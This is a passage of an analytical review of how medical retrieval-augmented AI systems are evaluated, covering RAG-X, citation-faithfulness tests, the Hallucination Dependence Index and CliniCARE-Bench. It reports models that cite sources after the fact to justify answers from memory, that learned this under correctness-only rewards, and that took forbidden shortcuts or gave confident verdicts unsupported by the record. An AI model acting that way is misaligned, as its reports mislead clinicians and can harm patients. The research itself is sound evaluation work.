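In MediEval, a model classifies a prewritten statement using a context that software has already chosen. The task has no search step, and the fine-tuned models don't write text. Qu and Färber list question answering and retrieval-augmented generation as future work. RAG-X, a four-way scheme for systems that do search, is based on whether the system found the evidence and whether it used it, rather than on truth and support.

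The error rates therefore don't show how often a system would make these mistakes in its own answers. A model might wrongly accept "atenolol treats reflux" when shown the sentence but never write it unprompted. The reverse is also possible, since GPT-4o was good at spotting false advice when asked but still repeated a clinician's harmful recommendations. The cells are also artificially balanced. A quarter of MediEval's statements are recombinations like the atenolol one, but these may be much rarer in real answers, or more common when the patient has a long list of drugs and diseases.

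A classifier like this could still be useful for checking another system's answers, by comparing each claim with the record and passing only those it labelled Q1. At Llama-3.3-70B's rate, it would block about 79 of every 100 claims like the atenolol one, and at the rate reported for CoRFu it would block all of them. It would probably do worse with the claim that metformin is safe at an eGFR of 22, because none of its training examples would have come from a record known to be wrong.

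## How RAG-X sorts answers by retrieval and use of evidence

*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) proposes a four-way scheme for medical systems that search for their evidence. It sorts responses by whether the search found the answer and whether the response kept to the retrieved text, rather than by truth and support. The scheme is meant to show developers which part of the system to repair. For example, if the search found the answer but the model didn't use it, a better search component won't help.

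### The two tests and the four cells

The first test is whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer, which comes with the benchmark. Software compares the reference answer with each retrieved passage in up to three ways:

1. It looks for the reference answer word for word.
2. If that fails, it checks whether at least 80% of the words overlap.
3. If that fails too, it compares meanings, using a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and accepts a similarity of at least 0.75.

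The search succeeds if at least one passage passes the comparison. Before comparing, the software expands abbreviations such as "AAA" (abdominal aortic aneurysm) and standardises the wording of ages and sexes.

For the second test, an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores how well the retrieved passages back up the response. A score of 0.7 or more counts as adherence. Crossing the two tests gives four cells:

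| Cell | Passages contain the reference answer? | Response adheres to the passages? | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective use | Yes | Yes | The model used the answer that the search found. |
| Information blindness | Yes | No | The search found the answer, but the model didn't use it. |
| Lucky guess | No | Yes | The search missed the answer, but the model gave a correct one anyway. |
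| Correct rejection | No | No | The search missed the answer, and the model rightly didn't follow irrelevant text. |

### The main result in counts

The main result comes from 59 questions about 11 guidelines from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends screening tests and other preventive care. The best system used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and gave it three passages per question. Sivakumar and colleagues report percentages, but with so few questions it is easy to recover the counts:

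| | Response adheres | Response does not adhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search found the answer** | 29 (effective use) | 5 (information blindness) | 34 |
| **Search missed the answer** | 20 (lucky guess) | 5 (correct rejection) | 25 |
| **Total** | 49 | 10 | 59 |

A separate measure scored 42 of the 59 answers as correct (71%), although the search had found the answer to only 34 questions (58%). Sivakumar and colleagues call this gap of 8 answers (14 percentage points) the "Accuracy Fallacy".

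The gap is the number of correct answers where the search missed, minus the number of wrong answers where it succeeded. The model therefore gave at least 8 correct answers without a successful search. It could have given as many as 25 if it also got 17 of the other 34 questions wrong.

The paper's abstract understates the problem by describing the gap as the distance between apparent success and "evidence-based grounding". Grounding requires both finding the answer and using it. Although 42 responses were scored correct, only 29 passed both tests, a gap of 22 points.

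### Neither test measures truth

By definition, a lucky guess is a correct response, but RAG-X doesn't check whether responses are correct when it sorts them. The first test compares the reference answer with the passages, and the second compares the response with the passages. A separate accuracy measure compares the response with the reference answer, but the paper doesn't break accuracy down by cell.

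The published figures do set limits. There were 42 correct answers, and the other three cells hold only 39 responses, so at least 3 of the 20 lucky guesses were correct. All 20 could have been. Both extremes fit the same published totals:

| Cell | Responses | Correct, if few lucky guesses were right | Correct, if all were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective use | 29 | 29 | 22 |
| Information blindness | 5 | 5 | 0 |
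| Lucky guess | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Correct rejection | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **59** | **42** | **42** |

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Without documents, Llama answered 35% of the questions correctly. At that rate, it would have answered about 9 of the 25 missed questions from memory, enough to produce the whole gap. About 7 of those 9 would be in the lucky guess cell, and the other 13 answers in that cell would be wrong. This is a rough estimate, since the missed questions may have been harder than average and the retrieved passages may have helped.

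The cell names are misleading in other ways too. A correct answer from memory that appears nowhere in the passages is a lucky guess in the ordinary sense, but a good judge would give it a low adherence score, so RAG-X would label it a correct rejection, just as it would a confident invention. If the model instead replied that the passages don't contain the answer, the judge might reasonably rate that as faithful to the passages, and RAG-X would then label an honest refusal a lucky guess.

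The 20 lucky guesses are therefore probably a mixture. In some, the judge may have been too generous. In others, the passages may have supported the response in words that the software failed to match, or the model may have faithfully repeated a passage that answered a different question. The paper recommends improving the search, which would help with only some of these.

The metformin note shows how far the labels can depart from the truth. Suppose the search returns only the note, in which the doctor writes that metformin is safe to continue at an eGFR of 22, and both tests work perfectly. The result depends on who wrote the reference answer:

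| Response | Reference answer copied from the note: "continue" | Reference answer based on the drug label: "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "It is safe to continue metformin." (false) | Effective use | Lucky guess |
| "She should stop metformin." (true) | Information blindness | Correct rejection |

With the first reference answer, the false response gets the scheme's best label, and the true response looks like a failure to read the evidence. With the second, the false response is labeled a "lucky guess", although it involves neither luck nor guessing. This problem matters less for the study's 59 questions, because their sources are published guidelines rather than patient records.

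To count lucky guesses, researchers have to score each answer for both correctness and support. *Offline-First Quantized AI* scores these separately for a maternal-health assistant, along with the relevance of the retrieved text. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) counts lucky guesses outside medicine, in 64 cases where a model needed to look something up. The model answered 54 correctly but had enough evidence for only 43. Of the 21 unsupported answers, 11 were right and 10 were wrong. The split was nearly even because each prompt had two hidden versions, one that made the model's guess right and one that made it wrong. When software detected the missing evidence and had the model look it up, all 64 answers were correct and supported.

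### How the matching affects the counts

The matching rules can also put responses in the wrong cell. Suppose the question is which men should have a scan for abdominal aortic aneurysm, and the reference answer is "men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked". A passage about "men aged 65 to 75 who have never smoked" shares eight of those nine words, or 89%, so it would pass the 80% test and the search would count as successful even though the passage is about the wrong group.

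The accuracy measure has a similar weakness. An answer counts as correct if its wording is close to that of the reference answer, if it is a list that shares enough items with the reference, or if it scores at least 0.70 for similarity in meaning to the reference. An answer that replaced "ever" with "never" would very probably count as correct.

The similarity score needed for a correct answer, 0.70, is also lower than the 0.75 needed for a successful search. Suppose the model copies a sentence from a retrieved passage, and the sentence's similarity to the reference answer is 0.72. If both tests use the same similarity model, as they appear to, RAG-X counts the answer as correct but the search as failed. It then labels the answer a lucky guess, even though the model used the passage as its developers wanted. Some of the 14-point gap may come from this difference in thresholds.

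An answer spread over several passages can cause the same problem, because the software looks for the whole reference answer in one passage at a time. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead assesses whether the text contains enough information for a definite answer, regardless of the reference answer. On 115 hard examples, searching for the reference answer agreed with human judgement 81% of the time and missed about a quarter of the texts that people considered sufficient. RAG-X's looser matching should miss fewer of these texts but produce more false matches like the one about men who never smoked.

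Joren and colleagues also found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were to questions the model got wrong with no text, so an incomplete passage can still help. A correct answer after a failed search may therefore draw on the retrieved text as well as the model's memory.

The small sample also makes the percentages uncertain. With only 59 responses, moving one to another cell changes a percentage by 1.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the lucky guess rate of 34% runs from about 23% to 47%. Sivakumar and colleagues also tested search on 1,500 other medical questions, but the four-cell breakdown excludes them and covers only one small model from 2024. A larger model would probably know more of the guidelines from training, making it harder to tell whether it had used the retrieved text.

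### Reliance

Even a response that belongs in the effective use cell may not show that the model relied on the retrieved passages, because an answer from memory that matches a passage gets the same adherence score. Llama answered 35% of the questions without documents, so it could perhaps have answered about 10 of the 29 in this cell without them.

To establish this third property, researchers have to change the evidence and see what happens to the answer, or examine the model's internal calculations. They can't establish it by comparing the answer with its source.

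Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, applied this idea to citations. Suppose a system answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that supports this. The citation is correct, but the model may have generated the answer from its training data and then selected a page to match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

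The researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters trained to answer from documents. The model answered a question and cited its sources. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens, added it to the end of a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. If the model now cited that document for the phrase, it was probably just matching words, because a stray phrase at the end of a document is not evidence.

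The model cited the altered document in up to 57% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions from the same collection, and got lower rates:

| Where the researchers added the phrase | Command R+ (Wallat and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B (Khan and Bhuyan) |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant document that the answer didn't cite | 57% | 14% |
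| A document that the answer cited for something else | 55% | 13% |
| An unrelated document | 12% | 11% |

Part of the difference comes from which cases each study counted. Wallat and colleagues counted only those where the phrase reappeared in the new answer (63% to 70% of all cases), while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Counting every case would probably lower Wallat and colleagues' 57% to about 40%, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as the models or the prompts. The rate also varied by subject matter. For relevant but uncited documents, it was 9% to 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 3% on a set based on other web pages.

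Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control without the phrase, which showed that counting citations anywhere in the answer could be misleading. When they added the phrase to a document that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited that document somewhere in its new answer 84% of the time. Without the phrase, it did so 100% of the time, because they had chosen the document on the basis that it was cited. The 13% in the table counts only citations attached to the right statement.

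In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the article was still available. They acknowledge that the model may have been clumsily following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered summary did contain those words. The test also can't prove that the original answer came from memory, but it does show that the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

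van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the RAG-X result. They ran it on the same question with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one, swapped parts of its internal calculations between the two runs, and observed which swaps changed its tendency to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal representation of its answer was not among the strongest influences. So the model may partly decide whether to cite separately from working out what to say, at least for the simple one-fact questions in the study.

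### Training and reliance

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't necessarily teach it to use its sources. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards based mainly on correct answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found in *MedAgent-R1* that this kind of training made a medical search model's citations worse. The training raised the model's accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of claims with a missing or unsupportive citation from 16.5% to 31.8%. They conclude that the model learned to answer from memory and fill in a justification afterwards. In one of their examples, an answer recommends the right heart drug but says that it cuts events by 38%, when the reduction in the trial was 14%.

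The researchers then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit for accuracy only if every claim in its justification had a supporting citation. The share of faulty claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. But this reward doesn't measure whether the model relied on the passages it cited, so a model could still earn it by answering from memory and then finding a passage that supported the answer.

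The strongest models know so much medicine that an answer's agreement with a document is weak evidence that the model relied on it. In *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), without any documents, GPT-5.6 correctly answered 912 of 1,000 questions from a set based on US medical licensing exams. The researchers then edited one statement in a supporting document so that it favoured a wrong option. When allowed to rely on its own knowledge, the model switched to that option on 9.8% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. When told to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken, it switched on 21.4%. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 24.3% and 41.7%.

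GPT-5.6's resistance is useful when a document is wrong about general medicine. But if the model usually keeps its own answer when a document contradicts it, an answer that matches a correct document is weak evidence that the model used the document.

### The Hallucination Dependence Index

Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, measure reliance on material closer to a patient's record. They used 119 lung cancer cases from a public research collection, with evidence from pathology, gene activity and clinical data. Each model worked from the same prompt with and without the evidence for a case, and an LLM judge looked for unsupported claims. The index is the share of a model's unsupported claims that disappears when it receives the evidence:

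index = (*H*<sub>without</sub> − *H*<sub>with</sub>) / *H*<sub>without</sub>

Here *H* is the rate of unsupported claims. The reason for comparing the two conditions is that a model may know enough about typical lung cancer cases to write plausible summaries without reading the evidence. An ordinary support score can't distinguish it from a model that reads carefully. Three invented models show the problem:

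| Model | Cases with unsupported claims, without evidence | With evidence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents when it has no evidence, but reads the evidence it gets | 80 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Usually declines to answer without evidence | 12 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0.33 |
| Writes much the same summary either way | 12 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0.33 |

All three models look equally good when they have the evidence. The index separates the first from the other two, but it doesn't separate the cautious second model from the third, which may hardly use the evidence. Gonehal and colleagues therefore also measure how much the two outputs overlap in content. High overlap suggests that the model is repeating information it already had.

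Gonehal and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. When the models had the evidence, their support scores ranged only from 81.9% to 93.2%, while the index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. They attribute GPT-5.4 mini's low index to refusals, because its two sets of outputs overlapped by only 3.2%.

They also report that the index reverses the safety ranking of the two Gemini models. With evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a support score of 93.2%, against 81.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Without evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash made unsupported claims in 64.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 91.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both measures, so the reversal seems to depend on treating a larger improvement as safer. Improvement is a doubtful measure of safety, because a model can show a larger improvement just by inventing more when it has no evidence. A high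 index is better understood as a sign that the evidence changes what the model writes.

The index also does not measure truth. The judge does not check the evidence itself, so a model that faithfully repeated another patient's test result would not lose points.

A model can often guess correctly from its training that a patient with type 2 diabetes takes metformin, though it can't know a new patient's eGFR that way. To test for such guesses, a developer could remove metformin from a copy of the record and ask again what the patient takes. If the model still lists metformin, its original answer may have been a guess. If the model drops it, the drug list affects the answer, so an out-of-date list will affect it too.

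## Separate scores for the conclusion and for the evidence

RAG-X sorts answers into cells without checking whether the answers are correct. Other evaluations check correctness and score the conclusion separately from the evidence behind it. Separate scores can reveal when a system stays close to its sources but reaches wrong conclusions.

### Wrong diagnoses with unchanged grounding

Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs*, describe a system that suggests diagnoses from a full blood count, a common test that measures red cells, white cells and platelets. It works in three steps:

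1. A neural network, the classifier, looks at how ten blood measurements change over time and ranks 103 possible diseases.
2. A search component puts the changes into words and finds the three closest matches among 19 descriptions of typical blood-count patterns, drawn from British clinical guidance.
3. GPT-4o-mini receives the classifier's top three diseases and the three descriptions. It writes a likely diagnosis, some alternatives, the supporting evidence and any caveats, and may cite only the descriptions.

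The researchers had only five blood counts for each disease, so they simulated the patients. GPT-4o then scored 96 of the answers from 1 to 5 on three scales. It could see the true diagnosis and the retrieved descriptions. These are the average scores, split by whether the classifier's first choice was right:

| Scale | Classifier right (88 answers) | Classifier wrong (8 answers) | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
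|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability of the diagnosis | 4.15 | 3.13 | 1.02 (0.17 to 1.88) |
| Grounding in the evidence | 3.60 | 3.63 | −0.02 (−0.46 to 0.42) |
| Clinical plausibility | 3.85 | 3.25 | 0.60 (0.19 to 1.01) |

When the classifier was wrong, the diagnoses got worse, but the answers stayed about as close to the retrieved text as before. A hospital that monitored only the grounding score would have missed the decline. Feto and colleagues conclude that developers should track diagnostic accuracy and grounding separately.

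The conclusion is sensible, but the right-hand column of scores is based on eight answers, so changing one answer's score by a point would move the column's average by 0.125. The confidence interval for grounding runs from a fall of 0.42 points when the classifier is wrong to a rise of 0.46, which is a wide range on a scale where most answers scored 3 or 4. The study therefore did not find a difference in grounding, but it did not show that there is none. Feto and colleagues also ran the significance tests after seeing the results, and choosing comparisons this way raises the risk of picking out a contrast that arose by chance. No clinician checked the judge's scores.

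The split also depends on the classifier rather than the final answer. The classifier was right in 88 cases, but only 69 answers mentioned the true diagnosis. In at least 19 cases, GPT-4o-mini left out a correct diagnosis that the classifier had ranked first. Feto and colleagues explain that the model could promote another disease when the retrieved descriptions favoured it. This is unsurprising, since 19 descriptions can't cover 103 diseases. These answers illustrate the problem better than the eight do, yet they count towards the "classifier right" column. Comparing the 69 answers that mentioned the true diagnosis with the 27 that didn't would be a more direct and less fragile test.

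### Four verdicts on 750 cases

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses real records and newer models. Clinicians helped develop its 25 scenarios, each built around a question a hospital might ask when reviewing past care, such as whether staff followed a sepsis protocol. The researchers applied each scenario to 30 patients in MIMIC-IV, for a total of 750 cases. An AI agent must itself search the patient's record, look up the relevant policy in a shared collection, and write a report with citations and one of four verdicts.

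One scenario is about whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The test is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In simplified form, the rules are:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Yes | Creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times its earlier level. |
| No | The record has at least two measurements from the 48 hours, and none shows such a rise. |
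| Indeterminate: lack of data | The record has no measurement from that period, or only one, which shows no rise. |
| Indeterminate: medically ambiguous | The patient is on long-term dialysis, so creatinine no longer reflects how well their own kidneys work. |

More evidence could settle a case that lacks data. A medically ambiguous case needs expert judgement even when the evidence is all there.

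Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) produced the reference verdicts, using the full rules for each scenario. They agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the other 11. Clinicians also reviewed a sample of the models' verdicts and agreed with all 46 unanimous ones and 18 of the 24 majority ones. But they worked from evidence the models had extracted, so they could easily have missed anything all three models overlooked.

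The 16 systems tested gave the reference verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. GPT-5.5 came first, half a point ahead of Claude Opus 5, but its ranking means little because it helped write the answer key.

Every system answered yes or no too often. The published percentages imply that the reference verdict was indeterminate in 150 cases, and the systems answered yes or no to between 21% and 55% of these. They made the opposite mistake, calling a case indeterminate when the record supported a definite answer, in only 7% to 17% of the other 600.

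Verdict accuracy measures whether the record supports the agent's conclusion, which is not quite the same as whether the conclusion is true, because the reference verdicts come from the record. A misfiled creatinine result could make the reference verdict yes for a patient whose kidneys are fine. If nobody measured her creatinine after the scan, the benchmark marks an answer of no as wrong even if her kidneys were unharmed. Some scenarios make the agent compare entries, for example by checking the order for a scan against the radiologist's report. An agent can then lose marks for trusting a single entry, but the reference verdict will still be wrong if all the entries are wrong.

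### Citation precision and evidence coverage

A report can cite evidence that doesn't back up its claims, or it can omit evidence that the verdict depends on. Chatrath and colleagues measure these faults separately:

- citation precision = claims that the cited evidence supports / all clinical claims in the report
- evidence coverage = required findings that the report addresses / all required findings

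Each scenario lists between four and eleven required findings. The kidney scenario requires every creatinine value in the period, whether the patient was on dialysis, and when the scan took place. A report that gave only one creatinine value and cited it correctly would have 100% precision but very poor coverage.

GPT-5.5 acted as the judge for both measures. These are the results for six of the systems, in percent:

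| System | Verdict accuracy | Citation precision | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 96.4 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 97.1 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 90.3 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4 | 96.4 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 93.0 | 73.2 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini had the same citation precision, although their verdict accuracy differed by nearly ten points. Across all 16 systems, the rankings for precision and accuracy had a correlation of −0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few systems. Failed claims usually went beyond the cited evidence. Outright contradictions were a third to a fifth as common.

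Chatrath and colleagues think that precision depends mainly on the harness, the software that runs a model and structures its work. Systems that shared a harness had similar scores, but three of the four harnesses ran only their own company's models, so the company's training could explain the similarity just as well.

They also describe a trade-off in which more precise systems cover less, but the evidence for it is weak (a correlation of −0.22). The Gemini systems were less precise than the GPT systems on average, and their coverage was slightly lower too.

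The systems handled patient facts better than policies. Citation precision for patient facts was at least 87% for every system. When a report cited a policy, the cited passage supported the claim only 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the system, though the judges were sometimes too strict about near-exact quotations. The reports also tended to leave out some policies that applied.

It isn't clear how much the systems relied on the policies. When the researchers took the policy collection away from five systems and reran 148 of the cases, accuracy changed by −4.7 to +2.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models may have already learned most of the rules in training.

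### Correct verdicts from bad investigations

Chatrath and colleagues report average precision and coverage, but not how either score differed between correct and incorrect verdicts. They do report how often a correct verdict involved a shortcut that clinicians had listed as forbidden for that scenario. Examples include inferring a complication from an administrative code alone, or treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. Many of the shortcuts rely on evidence that only appears to support the verdict, such as an order for a scan, which doesn't show that anyone performed it.

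"Defect-free accuracy" counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent took no forbidden shortcut. It was 4.8 to 14.8 points lower than ordinary accuracy. About 36 of GPT-5.5's 571 correct verdicts (6%) involved a shortcut, compared with about 111 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 545 (20%). Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from seventh place to twelfth when ranked by defect-free accuracy.

This measure detects misused evidence but not missing evidence, as one case shows. A patient with cirrhosis came into hospital with fluid in her abdomen and confusion caused by her liver disease. An infection of the fluid can trigger such confusion. Ruling it out required a fluid sample, and the record contained no sign that anyone had taken one, so the reference verdict was "lack of data".

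Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven said there was no infection. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to get credit for flagging that a likely cause had gone uninvestigated, and it still answered no. The three systems with the correct verdict met none of the criteria for a sound investigation, but they would get full credit under the definition of defect-free accuracy because they hadn't taken a forbidden shortcut.

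The patient may well have had no infection. If so, the seven systems gave a true answer that her record didn't support, and a doctor who relied on that answer might have skipped a test the patient needed.

### What retrieval did to truth and completeness

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts judge answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, including whether each statement was true. The models answered 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered once from memory and once with 16 retrieved passages from sources such as PubMed, textbooks and guidelines. Most of the experts' 80,502 judgements were about the passages and citations, while 15,970 were about whether a statement was true and 7,700 about whether an answer included an essential point.

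Retrieval made both models slightly worse:

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every essential point | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Essential points included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

Some of these changes are tiny, since a fall of one point is two answers out of 200. Still, retrieval didn't make answers more accurate here, although developers add it for that purpose.

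The likely reason is that the search found poor evidence. Only 22% of the passages supported any essential point, and for 31% of the questions none did. GPT-4o, working from memory, judged a level of 28 ng/mL for the hormone prolactin to be normal. With retrieval it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that didn't fit the patient's situation. When someone asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned pages about the Batman character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query helped. With both changes, Llama scored up to 12 points higher on one set of exam questions than it had from memory. Both models date from 2024, and retrieval may affect newer ones differently.

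Poor evidence also seems to have made Llama omit essential points it would otherwise have included. Of the essential points that no passage supported, it included 51.3% when answering without the passages but 44.8% when it had them.

Kim and colleagues also compared the truth of each statement with the source it cited:

| Source cited | True statements, GPT-4o | True statements, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
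| Relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Source that the model supplied from memory | 96.4% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o's statements were about as likely to be true when their citations were irrelevant as when they were relevant, so a reader could not infer from an irrelevant citation that a statement was probably false.

This table comes close to classifying each statement by both truth and support, but a passage counted as "relevant" if it supported at least one essential point of the correct answer, whether or not it supported the statement that cited it. A passage that supported only a wrong answer therefore counted as irrelevant. If a model repeated a false claim from such a passage, the claim would appear in the second row, along with claims that had no support.

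The experts also found truth harder to judge than evidence. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.51 on whether a statement was true, 0.76 on whether a passage was relevant, and 0.93 on which passage a citation referred to. This gives evaluators who want a reproducible score a reason to measure support rather than truth.

### One score for both

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), by contrast, use a single score for correctness and evidential support in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. They score the first of the rubric's seven domains, "Factual Accuracy & Groundedness", from 1 to 5. The only reason they give for joining the two is that they adapted the domain from the "factuality" category in a general survey of how to evaluate a model's reasoning. They write that their version "combines factual correctness with support from the case evidence".

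The definition has some merit because it requires general medical statements to be correct and claims about the patient to be supported by the evidence. In the metformin example, the answer would lose no marks for stating the rule about an eGFR below 30, which a strict support check would penalize because the rule isn't in the note. A score of 5 also requires an answer to separate documented findings, inferences and general knowledge wherever confusing them would matter.

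The lower scores are less informative. An answer can get a 2 for either significant factual errors or "plausible but unsupported fabrications", and a developer who sees only the 2 won't know which problem to fix.

The rubric is also written as if the case evidence always agrees with current medicine. A score of 4 requires every claim to be consistent with both, which is impossible when the doctor's note advises continuing metformin at an eGFR of 22. "Continue metformin" is dangerous and would presumably get a 1 as a contraindicated treatment. "Stop metformin" is correct but contradicts the note, so none of the score descriptions quite fits it. An answer that reported the note's advice and explained why it was wrong could earn a 5.

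Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores. They recommend reporting detailed scores alongside any overall score because "similar aggregate scores may conceal clinically important differences between models". The same argument applies to their first domain, though their scoring sheet has a line for the number of unsupported claims, which would recover some of the lost information if raters filled it in.

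### What evaluations usually report

Most evaluations of medical RAG don't measure support. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies from January 2024 to May 2026. They counted a study as evaluating grounding only if it compared the output with the retrieved evidence, not just with an outside reference.

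By this definition, 41 studies (26%) evaluated grounding. Only 22 (14%) did so for individual claims, sentences or citations, so at most 22 could have classified each claim by both truth and support. Human raters took part in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. Another 41 used an LLM judge, and 15 of those described measures to control its biases.

Even when a study reports both averages, they only limit the share of false but supported claims to a range, so the values of the four cells remain unknown. With CliniCARE-Bench, even a range can't be calculated, because accuracy counts whole verdicts while citation precision counts claims within a report. Suppose a report on the cirrhosis patient makes 20 claims. Nineteen are dates and test results with correct citations, and the last is an unsupported claim that she has no infection. The report's precision is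 95%, but its verdict depends on the unsupported claim. Another report could reach the right verdict, get one unimportant test result wrong, and also have a precision of 95%.

Some studies do publish one of the four cells. Feto and colleagues report that 46 of their 96 answers scored at least 4 on all three scales, but not how many of the other 50 had a good diagnosis with weak grounding, or the reverse. Defect-free accuracy gives the equivalent cell for verdicts and shortcuts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the approximate counts are:

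| | No forbidden shortcut | At least one forbidden shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct verdict** | 434 | 111 | 545 |
| **Wrong verdict** | not reported | not reported | 205 |

The total number of runs with a shortcut would fill both gaps. Chatrath and colleagues should already have this figure, because their judge checked for shortcuts in wrong verdicts as well as correct ones.
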